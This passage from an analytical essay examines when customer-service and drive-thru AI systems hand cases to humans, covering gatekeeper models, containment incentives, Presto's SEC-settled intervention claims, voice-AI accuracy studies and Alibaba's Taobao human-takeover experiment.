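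A boundary set by shift therefore needs a second rule for cases that the AI cannot finish. Some could wait until morning, but only if someone keeps track of them. SSA cancels any callback that its employees have not made by the end of the day. Fin stops offering a transfer if the business's workflow does not lead to a person. Intercom also warns that a customer who asks for restricted advice when no staff are online will get only a refusal. The rule that sends medical questions to people still applies at that hour, but no one is available to take them.

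Requests made at night can also differ from those made during the day. *Real-World Analysis of Organ Transplantation-Specific Agent Based on Large Language Model* examined what patients asked two hospital AI agents between 6 pm and 8 am, when medical staff were largely unavailable. Of the 10,665 enquiries to the general agent, 42.3% were about appointments, mostly from people planning the next day. Of the 694 enquiries to the specialist agent for transplant patients, 42.9% were general questions about matters such as symptoms and recovery, and 40.5% were about diet and lifestyle. If staff drew up a list of permitted request types from daytime appointment calls, it would fit the general agent's enquiries much better than the transplant agent's. An error about a symptom at 2 am may also do more harm than one during the day, because no nurse will see the conversation for hours.

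A low escalation rate at night is weak evidence that the cases are easy. *Rapidly Deployed Phone-Based COVID-19 Telemedicine Clinic in Lebanon* reports that human call-takers consulted the supervising doctor in 7.9% of daytime consultations, 4.6% in the evening and 1.8% overnight. The study attributes the difference partly to the supervisor's availability and partly to the small number of night calls. An AI's escalation rate could fall in the same way when fewer people are available to handle escalations.

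*New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes a boundary based on workload. The city's 911 centre lets an AI answer only when every operator is busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported. The AI asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. A caller who says yes is told that the centre knows about the crash and that they may hang up unless they were involved or have more information.

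This rule is well suited to a dangerous setting because doubtful cases always go to a person. Someone reporting a heart attack on the same street will answer no. The rule is weaker if there is a second crash at the same junction, because that driver could honestly answer yes and would then have to understand the instruction to stay on the line.

### When a first-line handler should pass a case on

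Operations researchers have studied this decision for decades as the gatekeeper problem. A gatekeeper is a first-line worker who can try to solve a customer's problem or refer it to a specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper whose chance of success falls as problems get more complex, and a firm that looks for the referral rate with the lowest cost.

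Dada and colleagues treat each case as a series of attempts, each with its own duration and chance of success. After every failure the gatekeeper can try again or transfer the customer. In a simplified version of their rule, another attempt is worthwhile when

ρ × c > τ × R,

where ρ is the chance that it works, c the cost of a transfer, τ the minutes it takes and R the value of a minute of the gatekeeper's time. If a transfer costs $6 and a four-minute attempt works half the time, the attempt saves $3 on average. When customers are waiting and a minute is worth $1, it costs $4, so the gatekeeper should transfer. When nobody is waiting, the minutes are nearly free and the gatekeeper should try again.

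People do respond to workload. *Gatekeepers at Work*, a study of a maternity unit, found that busy midwives referred more of the mothers with complex needs to doctors. In a simulation with a waiting room for six customers, Dada and colleagues found that a simple policy of transferring customers whenever three or more were waiting earned nearly as much as the best policy.

For a chatbot, R is close to zero, so any chance of success justifies another attempt. The chatbot in their model therefore tries everything it can before transferring a customer. This reasoning leaves out the customer's time. Suppose another attempt takes four minutes, has a 10% chance of working and saves the firm $0.60 on average. If the customer values a minute at $0.25, the attempt costs the customer $1, a net loss of $0.40 for the two combined.

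In the full model, customers who dislike the chatbot can choose a live agent or leave, which restrains the firm. At some cost levels, adding a chatbot improves the service because it takes over enough work for live agents to spend longer on each customer. The restraint is weaker at a public agency such as SSA, whose callers cannot get their benefits elsewhere.

### Incentives to keep cases from staff

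Managers can move the boundary without changing the rules by changing what they reward. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a US bank whose agents each transferred between 3.8% and 36.9% of requests for help with access to online banking. In 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard that linked transfers to bonuses and shift assignments. The median transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before to 8.9% in the six months after.

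Hathaway and colleagues ran experiments in which they could calculate the best decision, because the scorecard alone could not show whether agents were now transferring too few customers. Participants who paid a penalty for each transfer made fewer transfers than the penalty justified, while those who only earned a bonus for each solved request showed no such bias. Shumsky and Pinker had already proved that bonuses based only on referral rates do not always produce the best result for the firm, which may also need to reward the number of customers served.

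With AI, the usual measure is containment or deflection, the share of contacts that never reach staff. A firm saves wages on each of these contacts. The supplier may gain too. Intercom, for example, states that an escalation is "not a billable resolution". Its guide to Fin advises businesses to offer customers a person "sparingly", because most accept even when the AI could have solved the problem. Salesforce lists "lack of control" as a limitation of its default setting, which transfers callers as soon as they ask. It describes an alternative that can hold the request until the caller gives an email address, and presents fewer transfers as a benefit. Both companies have a reasonable case, since unnecessary transfers lengthen the queue for everyone else, but the same settings let a business make its staff very hard to reach.

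Containment figures do not distinguish customers who got an answer from those who gave up. Government Executive (2025) reported that SSA publicised in 2025 that "automated self-service options" or callbacks handled 90% of calls, although an employee still has to make each callback. The inspector general found the agency's published figures accurate, but the definitions made its service look better than it was. The average speed of answer in September 2025 was 7 minutes, but that figure counts everyone who accepted a callback as having waited zero minutes. Those callers waited about an hour, and callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes. In SSA's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the first contact had resolved their issue, but callers who dealt only with automation cannot take the survey.

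Figures for the same system can also differ widely. Motorola Solutions advertises a 71% deflection rate for the AI it supplies to the San Diego County Sheriff's non-emergency line. Government Technology's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the AI diverts nearly 20% of calls from dispatchers. The two figures may cover different periods or count different things, since the AI also directs callers to other desks. Cole suggests that a better measure is how often customers get in touch again about the same problem after the AI has "contained" their call.

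Customers adapt as well. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, tells its readers that they can try to bypass SSA's bot by saying "agent". As more people learn such a phrase, it becomes a weaker sign that a case is difficult, and businesses will be more tempted to respond with an offer or another question. Anger is an even worse trigger, because if a business escalates on words like "ridiculous", customers who know this reach a person sooner than patient customers with harder problems.

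### Rules compared with scores

An operator can read a rule, test it before launch and later check in the log whether the system followed it. Customers can also understand a rule more easily than a threshold that changes with the length of the queue.

Rules are limited because they treat every case of a type alike. Arlington's callers used the procedure for towed cars 9,536 times in about seven months. Most people whose car has vanished from a private car park probably need the towing portal, but a few will be victims of theft, and texting them a link delays the police report. The system still records a successful diversion, because the subject matches and the caller confirms it. Rules can also send staff requests that automation could handle. For example, a rule that sends staff every message mentioning a lawyer will include a law firm's request for a copy of its invoice.

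A confidence score might not catch the stolen car either, because the caller's words fit the type perfectly, but a call-taker could ask whether the car park had any towing signs. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping* calls such information soft, meaning that frontline staff can get it from a customer but it never enters the data. The paper weighs the value of this information against the risk that incentives will distort people's referrals, as at the bank. When there is little soft information, an algorithm should decide the routing if the distortion is larger than the standard deviation of that information. An algorithm that screens cases before a human gatekeeper sees them helps with hard cases that the gatekeeper would have kept, but not with easy ones that the gatekeeper passes on needlessly.

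Operators can combine rules with scores, as in Fin's workflows, which can branch both on whether the topic is fraud and on whether the AI's confidence is high. It makes sense to first apply the rules for categories that must go to a human, so that no score can override them, and to use confidence only within the types the AI is allowed to handle. The operator still has to draw a separate audit sample from each type. If 1% of the towing calls are really thefts, the 299 checks from the earlier table will probably include one, but only if all 299 are towing calls. If the checks are spread over all calls, and a tenth of those are towing calls, the chance of including one of these thefts falls to about 26%.

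## What intervention rates show in drive-thrus

Restaurant chains and their suppliers often judge voice AI by how seldom an employee has to step in. A low intervention rate can be a sign that the AI takes orders well or that staff have stopped listening. It can also come from leaving some of the human helpers out of the count, as the US company Presto Automation did with its drive-thru system, Presto Voice.

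### The people Presto did not count

Presto told investors that its product eliminated human order-taking, and it reported "non-intervention" rates of 95%. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against the company for misleading statements. According to the SEC (2025), the vast majority of orders placed through the version built on Presto's own speech recognition needed human help.

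Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog on securities regulation, gives the details of the order. Restaurants began receiving the first version that used Presto's own technology in September 2022, and human agents had to enter every order in that version. In a more advanced pilot version, agents entered about 70% of orders between June and December 2023. The agents worked off site, and the 95% figure included every order that went through without help from restaurant staff, even if an agent entered it.

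Suppose 100 drivers order through a system like the first version. A remote agent types in all 100 orders, and restaurant employees have to help with five. The non-intervention rate by Presto's definition is 95%, but the automation rate is zero. For the pilot version, the automation rate could not have been much above 30%.

Both figures are useful, because a restaurant manager wants to know how often the system interrupts the crew and an investor wants to know how much it saves in wages. An analyst who covered Presto's shares thought the 95% figure counted only orders taken without any human help. Some Presto executives had recognised that the wording could be confusing, but the company clarified it only after learning of the SEC's investigation in October 2023. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

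Presto later dropped the remote agents, who had worked in the Philippines. Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* describes the replacement, Pure AI, which made restaurant employees the fallback. Presto also loosened the confidence limits so the AI would get further into an order before an employee stepped in. Gee Lefevre, the interim chief executive, argued that the remote agents had stepped in too often and kept the AI from learning from unusual orders.

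Lefevre had a point, because an agent who takes over an order the AI would have completed correctly wastes effort and hides what the AI could do. But looser limits reduce the intervention rate at once, before the AI has learned anything. Presto warned the test restaurants that Pure AI would probably do worse at first. Lefevre said Pure AI's efficiency later became "significantly higher" than that of the version with agents, but declined to give numbers. Because the intervention rate depends partly on software settings, a fall in it is little evidence that the AI has improved unless accuracy holds up.

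### Wrong orders that no employee touched

Mystery shoppers can measure accuracy independently because they know what they ordered and can check the bag. For Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), shoppers made 120 visits in June and July 2025 to three chains that were introducing voice AI. The approximate counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Who took the order | Share of visits | Accuracy | Orders | Wrong orders |
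|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 72% | 81% | about 86 | about 16 |
| AI first, then an employee | 21% | 95% | about 25 | about 1 |

On the remaining 7% of visits, the AI only greeted the customer.

The drive-thru's silent errors were the wrong orders that about 16 customers received after dealing only with the AI. Employees most often stepped in because the AI could not handle a customisation, answer a question or process an item that had run out, problems that can show up during the conversation. Customisations also accounted for 62% of the AI's wrong orders. Employees therefore took over some of the customisations the AI could not handle, but the AI accepted others and got them wrong.

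Satisfaction scores did not indicate a problem either. Among shoppers whose whole order the AI took, 97% were satisfied, compared with 95% of those transferred to an employee and 91% of shoppers in the main study of 13 chains. Intouch Insight attributes the high scores partly to speed and partly to the novelty of ordering from an AI.

Some of the 16 errors probably happened in the kitchen. Shoppers judged the food they received, and a worker can put ice in a drink that the AI correctly entered without it. In the main study, 13% of orders were wrong, and about half of those errors involved ice. The 16 wrong orders are therefore best read as an upper limit on the AI's mistakes in the conversation.

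The gap between 81% and 95% may not reflect a benefit from human help, because the transferred group is only about 25 orders, and one more mistake would have cut its accuracy by four percentage points. If employees and the AI were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the employees' favour would still occur about 6% of the time.

No one assigned orders to the two groups at random. The transferred orders may have been harder than average, in which case the figures understate how well the employees did. On the other hand, a customer who has just given up on a machine may speak more carefully, and an employee called in to fix a problem may pay more attention than usual. The 87% accuracy in the main study is a better guide to how accurate employees would be if they took every order. It is six points above the AI's accuracy, less than half the gap between the two groups.

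### One intervention and nine mistakes

A separate study, Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025), allows a comparison between chains. In January 2025, shoppers made 40 visits to each of three chains, Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's, at restaurants with voice AI. Every shopper had to request a customisation. The results should not be pooled with those of the summer study. The counts are again calculated from published percentages.

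| Chain | Visits with an employee intervention | Wrong orders | Shoppers who found the AI "easy and smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 1 of 40 (3%) | 9 of 40 | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 40 | 57% |
| Wendy's | 13 of 40 (33%) | 8 of 40 | 23% |

At Bojangles, an employee intervened on one visit, so at least eight of the nine wrong orders went out without intervention. Taco Bell's employees intervened 12 times as often, and its orders were the most accurate of the three. But Wendy's had the highest intervention rate and almost as many wrong orders as Bojangles, so frequent intervention did not guarantee accuracy. In Intouch Insight's 2024 study of ordinary drive-thrus, 11% of orders were wrong, equivalent to four or five in 40.

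Bojangles also had the largest share of shoppers who found ordering easy. A system that accepts every request without asking questions is pleasant to use, but customers discover a mistake only when they open the bag.

The 3% intervention rate has since become a selling point. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* presents it as a sign of the maturity of Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles, but leaves out the chain's 78% accuracy. Intouch Insight's *Can a Voice AI Drive-Thru Become Your Best Order Taker?* highlights both figures, noting that Bojangles had almost no interventions but scored 11 points below the accuracy benchmark.

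In *What it takes to hit 100 million drive thru orders per year*, the supplier, Hi Auto, reports much better figures of 93% completion and 96% accuracy across its customers. The 31 correct orders out of 40 visits are a small sample, compatible with a true accuracy of about 62% to 88%, but even the top of that range is below 96%. The system may have improved since January 2025, and the two measures may also differ. A supplier can compare what the customer said with what the system entered, which leaves out the kitchen's mistakes, while a shopper counts everything wrong with the food.

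### The 2026 round

Intouch Insight repeated the summer study in June and July 2026 at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. The AI took part in 92 of the 120 visits and completed 77 orders alone. Intouch Insight reports that order accuracy at restaurants with AI rose to 90.8%, from 82.5% a year earlier. Its *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) reports that accuracy at these restaurants was now higher than with employee-led ordering at the same chains.

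The 90.8% appears to include the 28 visits on which the AI took no part of the order. It equals 109 correct orders out of 120, and no whole number of correct orders gives that percentage for the 92 the AI took part in or the 77 it completed alone. The AI's own accuracy could therefore be higher or lower. Even if all 11 wrong orders were among those 77, the AI got 66 of them right, or 86%, compared with 81% in summer 2025.

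The AI also handed over fewer orders. It failed to complete 15 of the 92 orders it took part in, or 16%, compared with the 21% it transferred in 2025. Fewer handoffs together with better accuracy are much stronger evidence of improvement than a low intervention rate alone.

Part of the gain may still have other causes. Ten more correct orders out of 120 is a modest difference for samples of this size. The set of chains also changed between Intouch Insight's rounds, with Bojangles in the January 2025 tests and Burger King in the 2026 tests. Removing Bojangles from the January figures would raise their average accuracy from 83% to 86% without any system improving.

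The 28 visits without AI also complicate the comparison. If employees had switched the system off because the queue was long, they would have handled those orders entirely themselves without adding to the intervention rate. Taco Bell plans to coach restaurants on when to use the AI, which makes this plausible. Customers also still did some of the correcting, since nearly three in ten had to repeat part of their order, only slightly fewer than the 34% in 2025.

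### Who is using voice AI at the end of 2026

Chains have continued to expand, and most of the performance figures come from companies with an interest in the result.

| Chain | Scale | Reported result | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taco Bell | more than 890 restaurants in 38 states | early signs of lower staff turnover | its supplier, Omilia |
| Bojangles | nearly 500 restaurants | 98% "success rate" | a company news release |
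| Checkers and Rally's | 1.1 million AI orders a month | crew interventions halved since January | the company |
| McDonald's | five US test restaurants in June | 90% of orders without "human escalations" | a franchise owner |

*Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) gives the chain's scale. The Bojangles figures come from a 2026 QSR Web article, *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders*. At more than a million orders a week, a 98% success rate would leave some 20,000 unsuccessful orders, or about 40 per restaurant. The number of customers affected depends greatly on whether "success" means a correct meal or just a completed conversation.

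PYMNTS reported in December 2026 that Checkers and Rally's, a chain that once used Presto, plans to have voice AI at more than 360 drive-thrus by the end of March 2027. The chain's interventions have halved, which could mean a fall from 40% of orders to 20%, or from 4% to 2%. The first would change the crew's workload far more. Either fall could come from better speech recognition or from looser confidence limits like Presto's, and the chain would need to publish its accuracy over the same months to show which.

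In 2024 McDonald's ended its first AI ordering test, run with IBM, which had reached more than 100 restaurants and produced viral videos of botched orders. Its second system, ArchIQ, uses Google's technology. The 90% in the table is the share of orders the AI completes without an employee, and it comes from a franchise owner's post quoted in ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). By October Sataua was reporting McDonald's claim that the system is accurate more than 90% of the time, which is a different measure. If the AI completed 90 of every 100 orders alone and got 90% of those right, nine customers would receive a wrong order without an employee stepping in.

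ArchIQ, which McDonald's will start to roll out in the US in 2027, also weighs bags before they leave the window, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Weighing can reveal that somebody forgot the fries. But if the system compares the weight with the order as the AI entered it, weighing cannot reveal that the AI entered the wrong burger, because the bag's weight will match the mistaken order.

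Chick-fil-A has decided against AI order-taking (Betz, 2026, *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*). Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, bases the decision on hospitality, and the shoppers' results suggest why. In Intouch Insight's main 2025 study, Chick-fil-A was the slowest of the 13 chains, at just over seven minutes a visit, and its accuracy was average, at 87%. Yet 98% of its shoppers were satisfied, which tied with the drinks chain Dutch Bros for the highest score in the study.

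### What should trigger a handoff

Sherwood News' *Taco Bell is named the fastest drive-thru for a fifth year* mentions in passing an order for 18,000 cups of water associated with Taco Bell's AI drive-thrus. Any employee would know that something was wrong, but several of the usual rules for handing an order to a human might miss it.

A very large order of water could get a high confidence score, because the words may be clear and water is an ordinary thing to order. A list of permitted requests would also allow it. A limit on the value of an order, like the $500 rule in the Fin example, would not stop it if the restaurant gives water away. A limit on quantity would catch it, and a programmer can add one in a few minutes.

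That limit would do little about everyday mistakes, however. One shopper in the January 2025 study reported that the AI had added five salads, and that a human confirmed the right quantity only after the shopper spoke up. The prank order is easy to detect because it is impossible to fulfil, but an office could plausibly order five salads for lunch. To catch this error, a chain would have to set the limit at four, and employees would then have to take over whenever a family wanted five drinks.

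The conversation offers better signals. The shopper with the salads objected, and a customer's rejection of what the system reads back is strong evidence of an error. A customer repeating something is weaker evidence. If the AI had handed over every order in which that happened, employees would have taken over about a third of the orders in summer 2025, including many that the AI would have got right on the second try. It makes more sense to allow one repetition and transfer the customer after a second failure on the same item.

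Rules of this kind don't help when the customer doesn't notice a mistake. Restaurants therefore show the order on a screen or read it back, which in effect makes the customer the reviewer. In the main 2026 study, 85% of visits included some confirmation, but only 44% had a confirmation board. Customers are not very reliable reviewers either. One customer who received coleslaw instead of fries did not check the receipt until after driving away.

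If the AI hands the order for 18,000 cups to an employee, the intervention rate rises, even though the handoff was clearly right. A chain that ranked restaurants or paid a supplier by that rate would discourage the handoffs it needs. It would do better to audit a sample of the orders the AI completed and count the wrong ones, and to count unnecessary handoffs separately.

### The employee who is also packing food

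Presto's remote agents only had to listen and enter orders. The restaurant employees Presto later made the fallback may be filling drinks, taking payment or packing bags when the AI fails. They have to notice the request for help, stop what they are doing and find out what the customer has already ordered, while the cars behind wait.

The AI takes away hard work. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) describes working the headset as the hardest job during the dinner rush, because one worker takes orders from a line of cars and repeats them over the noise of the road. Erika Burkhardt, chief legal officer of Taco Bell's parent company, Yum Brands, said that voice AI was making the job easier and helping to keep staff. Omilia, which supplies the AI, reported early signs of lower turnover. Both companies benefit from this account, but workers plausibly prefer a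 shift with fewer orders to take.

The intervention rate determines how much work remains for employees. At a restaurant with 300 drive-thru orders a day, a 3% rate means nine interruptions, or one every 80 minutes on average over a 12-hour day. The employee can do other tasks in between, but will be in the middle of one when interrupted, and may be out of practice at taking orders. A 30% rate means 90 interruptions, or one every eight minutes. Somebody then has to stay near the headset, so the restaurant saves less labour.

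These figures cover only the orders on which someone intervenes. To catch silent errors too, an employee would have to listen to all 300 conversations. Such live supervision would use up much of the attention the AI was supposed to free. An employee who is also packing food will probably listen to some orders closely and others hardly at all.

The headset may also carry other messages. Burger King has been testing an AI assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI powered headsets*). Patty speaks to employees through their headsets, can recite recipes and warns managers about low stock. The system also tracks how friendly workers are to customers. In a restaurant that used both Patty and an AI order-taker, an employee would have to listen for ordering mistakes through the same earpiece.

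The shoppers' studies offer only indirect evidence of how well employees cope. A shopper can tell when an employee speaks up, but when no one does, the shopper cannot tell whether an employee heard a mistake and was too busy to correct it or never heard it. One shopper in January tried repeatedly to change an order and wrote that the staff "eventually answered", which suggests a delay but does not show how common delays are.

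Restaurants with AI did not consistently provide better service. In January 2025 shoppers rated friendliness higher at these restaurants than in the ordinary benchmark (83% against 79%), which fits the claim that the AI leaves employees more time for customers at the window. In the summer study they rated it lower (72% against 78%). By 2026 the average visit took 5 minutes 14 seconds at restaurants with AI and 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same chains in the main study, so any time the AI freed did not make the queue move noticeably faster. The restaurants may have used that time for other work or scheduled fewer people.

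A chain could measure missed corrections directly by comparing recordings of AI-completed orders with what the system entered, at busy and quiet hours. If employees correct mistakes only when they have time, more wrong entries should get through during the rush, even if the AI performs equally well all day. Noise and complicated orders can make the AI worse at dinner time, so the chain would have to use the AI's entries before any correction as the baseline. The comparison should also leave out kitchen errors, which may increase at the same hours. Bag checks alone would mix all of these together. In the main 2025 study, accuracy fell from 90% in the afternoon to 86% at dinner, even though employees normally took the orders at those drive-thrus.

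## Taking over a conversation the AI has begun

A drive-thru employee who takes over an order has to find out what the customer has already asked for. Someone who takes over a text chat can read everything written so far, but still starts at a disadvantage.

In one example from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, a customer had paid 653 for a product and got only 598 back. An AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. After three exchanges, a human worker took over, asked the customer to wait, and then asked them to confirm an order number. The worker found that the missing money was a service fee the customer had not claimed, and refunded it.

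Before solving the problem, the worker had to reconstruct a case the AI had already examined, while the customer asked "Where is my money?" Other customers were probably waiting too, because Taobao's workers handle an average of about three chats at once.

### Out of the loop

Engineering psychologists use the term "situation awareness" to mean knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on how people lose it when a machine does the work. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then had the program fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much situation awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept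 while the program was working.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People take in less when they watch a machine make choices than when they make the choices themselves. Later work, such as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored ways to share a task between a person and a computer that keep the person involved.

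Although handling a customer's complaint differs from navigating, the finding suggests why a transcript only partly prepares the person who takes over. The transcript contains the AI's questions but not always its reasons for asking them, and the person has not yet formed a theory of what went wrong. They also have little time to read. In the trial described next, workers who took over a chat replied to each message in about 20 seconds on average.

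### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Taobao with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. The workers did gig work remotely, and Alibaba paid them per chat.

Alibaba's system first classified each chat as AI-eligible, meaning it concerned a standard problem that the AI could resolve alone, or AI-ineligible, meaning it needed a person throughout. Only 5.8% were eligible. In those, a large language model identified the issue from the order and earlier chats, asked the customer questions, and followed the same written procedures as the human workers.

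Two programs monitored every AI chat. One checked for wording that suggested frustration or other negative emotion. The other checked whether the customer's request had changed to one outside the eligible types. Either program could escalate the chat to the worker assigned to that chat. The worker could also watch the AI's chats on a separate screen and take over without an alert. After any takeover, the worker finished the chat.

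The trial ran from August 15 to 31, 2024. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the AI on eligible chats and handled their other chats themselves. The 345 workers in the control group handled all their chats themselves. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the first two weeks of August and the trial.

Across all chats, the AI shortened the average chat by 3%. It made no clear difference to customers' ratings or to repeat contact (a customer returning about the same issue within seven days). But ratings moved in opposite directions in the two types of chat. On AI-eligible chats, ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale and duration fell by about 15%. On the chats that people still handled alone, ratings rose by 0.091 points and duration fell by 2%.

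That gain came from workers having a little more attention to spare. They had as many chats open at once as before, but the AI was typing in some of them. They switched away from each AI-ineligible chat slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from it, out of a typical three and a half minutes. This benefit might have disappeared if Alibaba had given each worker more chats to fill the freed time.

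The balance also depends on the small share of chats the AI handled. If both effects on ratings stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once AI-eligible chats made up more than about 18% of the total. That figure is rough because the benefit could grow as the AI took over more work. Still, a company could not assume that a result from 6% of its chats would hold at 60%.

### Four ways an AI chat could end

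To find out when human help worked, Wang and colleagues divided 11,069 AI-eligible chats in the treatment group by how they ended. They matched each one with a similar chat that a control worker had handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the request went beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
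| Emotional escalation: a program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | up 6.0 percentage points | down 0.928 |
| The worker took over before any alert | 12.3% | 10% longer | down 3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | down 0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | no clear change | down 0.858 |

The paper's figures for changes in duration, including 64.6% for the last group, are log-scale estimates stated directly as percentages. The table converts these estimates to actual percentage changes, so its reductions are smaller and its increases larger.

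After technical escalations, workers fully made up for the AI's limits, though the customer spent more time in the chat. After emotional escalations, customers waited longest, came back more often and gave much lower ratings.

The chats with no escalation contributed more to the fall in ratings on AI-eligible chats, because there were four times as many of them. Weighted by the shares in the table, they account for about two thirds of the fall, while emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. Better takeovers would therefore have recovered only a small part of the lost satisfaction.

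Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in these chats to the AI's style of communication, because its customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. That is plausible, but customers who give up don't come back either. When Wang and colleagues repeated the main analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found that repeat contact on AI-eligible chats rose by 2.5 percentage points, so the AI may not have resolved problems as well as people did.

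The AI finished 35% of these chats without a takeover, but it saved a larger share of the work. Workers who took over needed a little over five exchanges with the customer to finish, which averages about 3.5 exchanges of human work across all AI chats, including those with no takeover. A typical Taobao chat takes about seven exchanges, so if eligible chats are normally of average length, the AI saved about half the exchanges. This estimate leaves out the time workers spent watching the AI.

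### What the matching can't show

Alibaba assigned workers at random, so the AI very probably caused both overall changes (the 0.412 drop and the 0.091 gain). It did not randomly assign chats to the four groups in the table, so those comparisons depend on the matching, which used 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past performance and the tone of the customer's first message.

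Matching on the first message doesn't account for what happened afterwards. The emotional group contains only chats in which a program detected frustration or doubt. The matched control chats began similarly, but many of those customers presumably stayed calm. Some customers would have become angry whoever answered, and angry customers tend to give low ratings. The 0.928 drop therefore combines the effects of anger that the AI caused, anger that would have arisen anyway, and any weakness in how the worker handled the chat after taking over.

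The same problem makes the AI look better than it was in the chats that never escalated. The monitoring programs had removed the customers who became visibly frustrated, while the matched control chats still included such people. The true drop in ratings for the chats that never escalated may therefore be larger than 0.858.

Alibaba could make a fairer comparison with its existing records. It could run the frustration detector on the control workers' chats, find where the detector would have raised an alert, and compare what happened next with what happened after a takeover. Both groups would then be customers who had become upset.

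The AI probably caused some of the anger, since most customers in the emotional group did not arrive angry. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (extremely negative), their first messages averaged 1.73, slightly milder than the 1.84 in the technical group.

### Did the workers give up?

Workers seem to have tried less hard after emotional escalations than after technical ones. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0. A language model that scored the transcripts rated workers as proactive in 44% of the emotional cases and 58% of the technical ones. It also scored them lower in the emotional cases for seeking information and offering solutions, but about the same for empathy.

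Wang and colleagues attribute this to learned helplessness, the passivity that sets in when people come to believe their actions make no difference. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, makes the same argument in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, saying that human agents put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

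The trial gave workers few chances to learn this from the AI's failures. Before matching, there were 972 emotional escalations among 302 workers, or about three per worker in 17 days. The workers averaged about a year's experience and must have dealt with many angry customers before the trial, so they may already have held the belief. But then it would be a general reaction to angry customers, and control workers should show it too.

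Workers' later entry into emotional chats explains part of the pattern, even if their motivation was unchanged. Workers contributed 43% of all exchanges in the emotional group and 65% in the technical group, which Wang and colleagues count as a sign of lower engagement. However, the AI had about seven exchanges before a typical emotional escalation and about three before a technical one, so the worker's share would be smaller in the emotional chats even if the worker did as much. Workers had 5.1 exchanges after emotional escalations and 5.5 after technical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They may also have asked fewer questions because the AI had already asked them, or sent fewer messages because the customer left.

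Alibaba's pay rules gave workers another reason to hold back. The company multiplied the pay per chat by a quality bonus on AI-ineligible chats, but paid by volume alone on AI-eligible ones, whether the AI or the worker finished them. A worker who patiently won back an angry customer on an AI-eligible chat earned nothing extra and lost time that could have gone to chats with a bonus.

Pay cannot be the whole explanation either. The same pay rule applied to technical escalations, where ratings did not fall, and it seems to have covered the eligible chats that control workers handled alone. Pay could still have mattered most with angry customers, because when good work and minimal work pay the same, people are most likely to cut back on the parts they find unpleasant. That would also fit the steady empathy ratings, since writing a polite phrase takes much less effort than tracing a missing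 refund.

Selection and late timing probably explain much of the difference between the groups, and the pay rule gave workers little reason to do more than the minimum. Learned helplessness remains possible, but the experiment did not test for it separately. Alibaba could test for it by paying a random half of the workers a quality bonus on takeovers. If their effort after emotional escalations rose to the level seen after technical ones, that would show the workers had not been helpless.

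### When to step in

Takeovers that workers initiated went better than emotional escalations. Workers stepped in earlier, after the customer had had about three or four exchanges with the AI, and put in about as much effort as in technical cases. Customers still rated these chats 0.524 points lower than fully human ones, so taking over early reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

But workers chose these chats and may have picked the ones they knew how to fix. To measure the effect of timing alone, Alibaba would have to make the frustration detector more sensitive for a random half of the workers.

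A more sensitive detector would also send more calm customers to a person. Judging by Alibaba's figures, this would take up workers' time more than it would lower satisfaction, because customers who stayed with the AI to the end gave low ratings anyway. A bigger objection is that customers can fake anger to reach a person. The Daily Upside reports research finding that a weaker emotion detector can sometimes leave people better off overall, because customers gain less by exaggerating their feelings.

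Counting exchanges avoids this problem. Emotional escalations typically came after about seven exchanges with the AI, so a rule that offered a human agent after five exchanges without progress would reach many of these customers sooner, without waiting for them to sound angry. The rule would also interrupt some chats that the AI was about to finish, so a company would need to check how many exchanges its successful chats usually take.

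### Keeping the person in the chat

The Taobao AI dates from 2024, and agents at the end of 2026 are far more capable. A current system would probably need fewer technical escalations, which were the largest group. The remaining escalations would then be harder on average, and workers might not handle them as well as they did in 2024. A better AI might also write in a way customers like more, which would reduce the largest source of low ratings.

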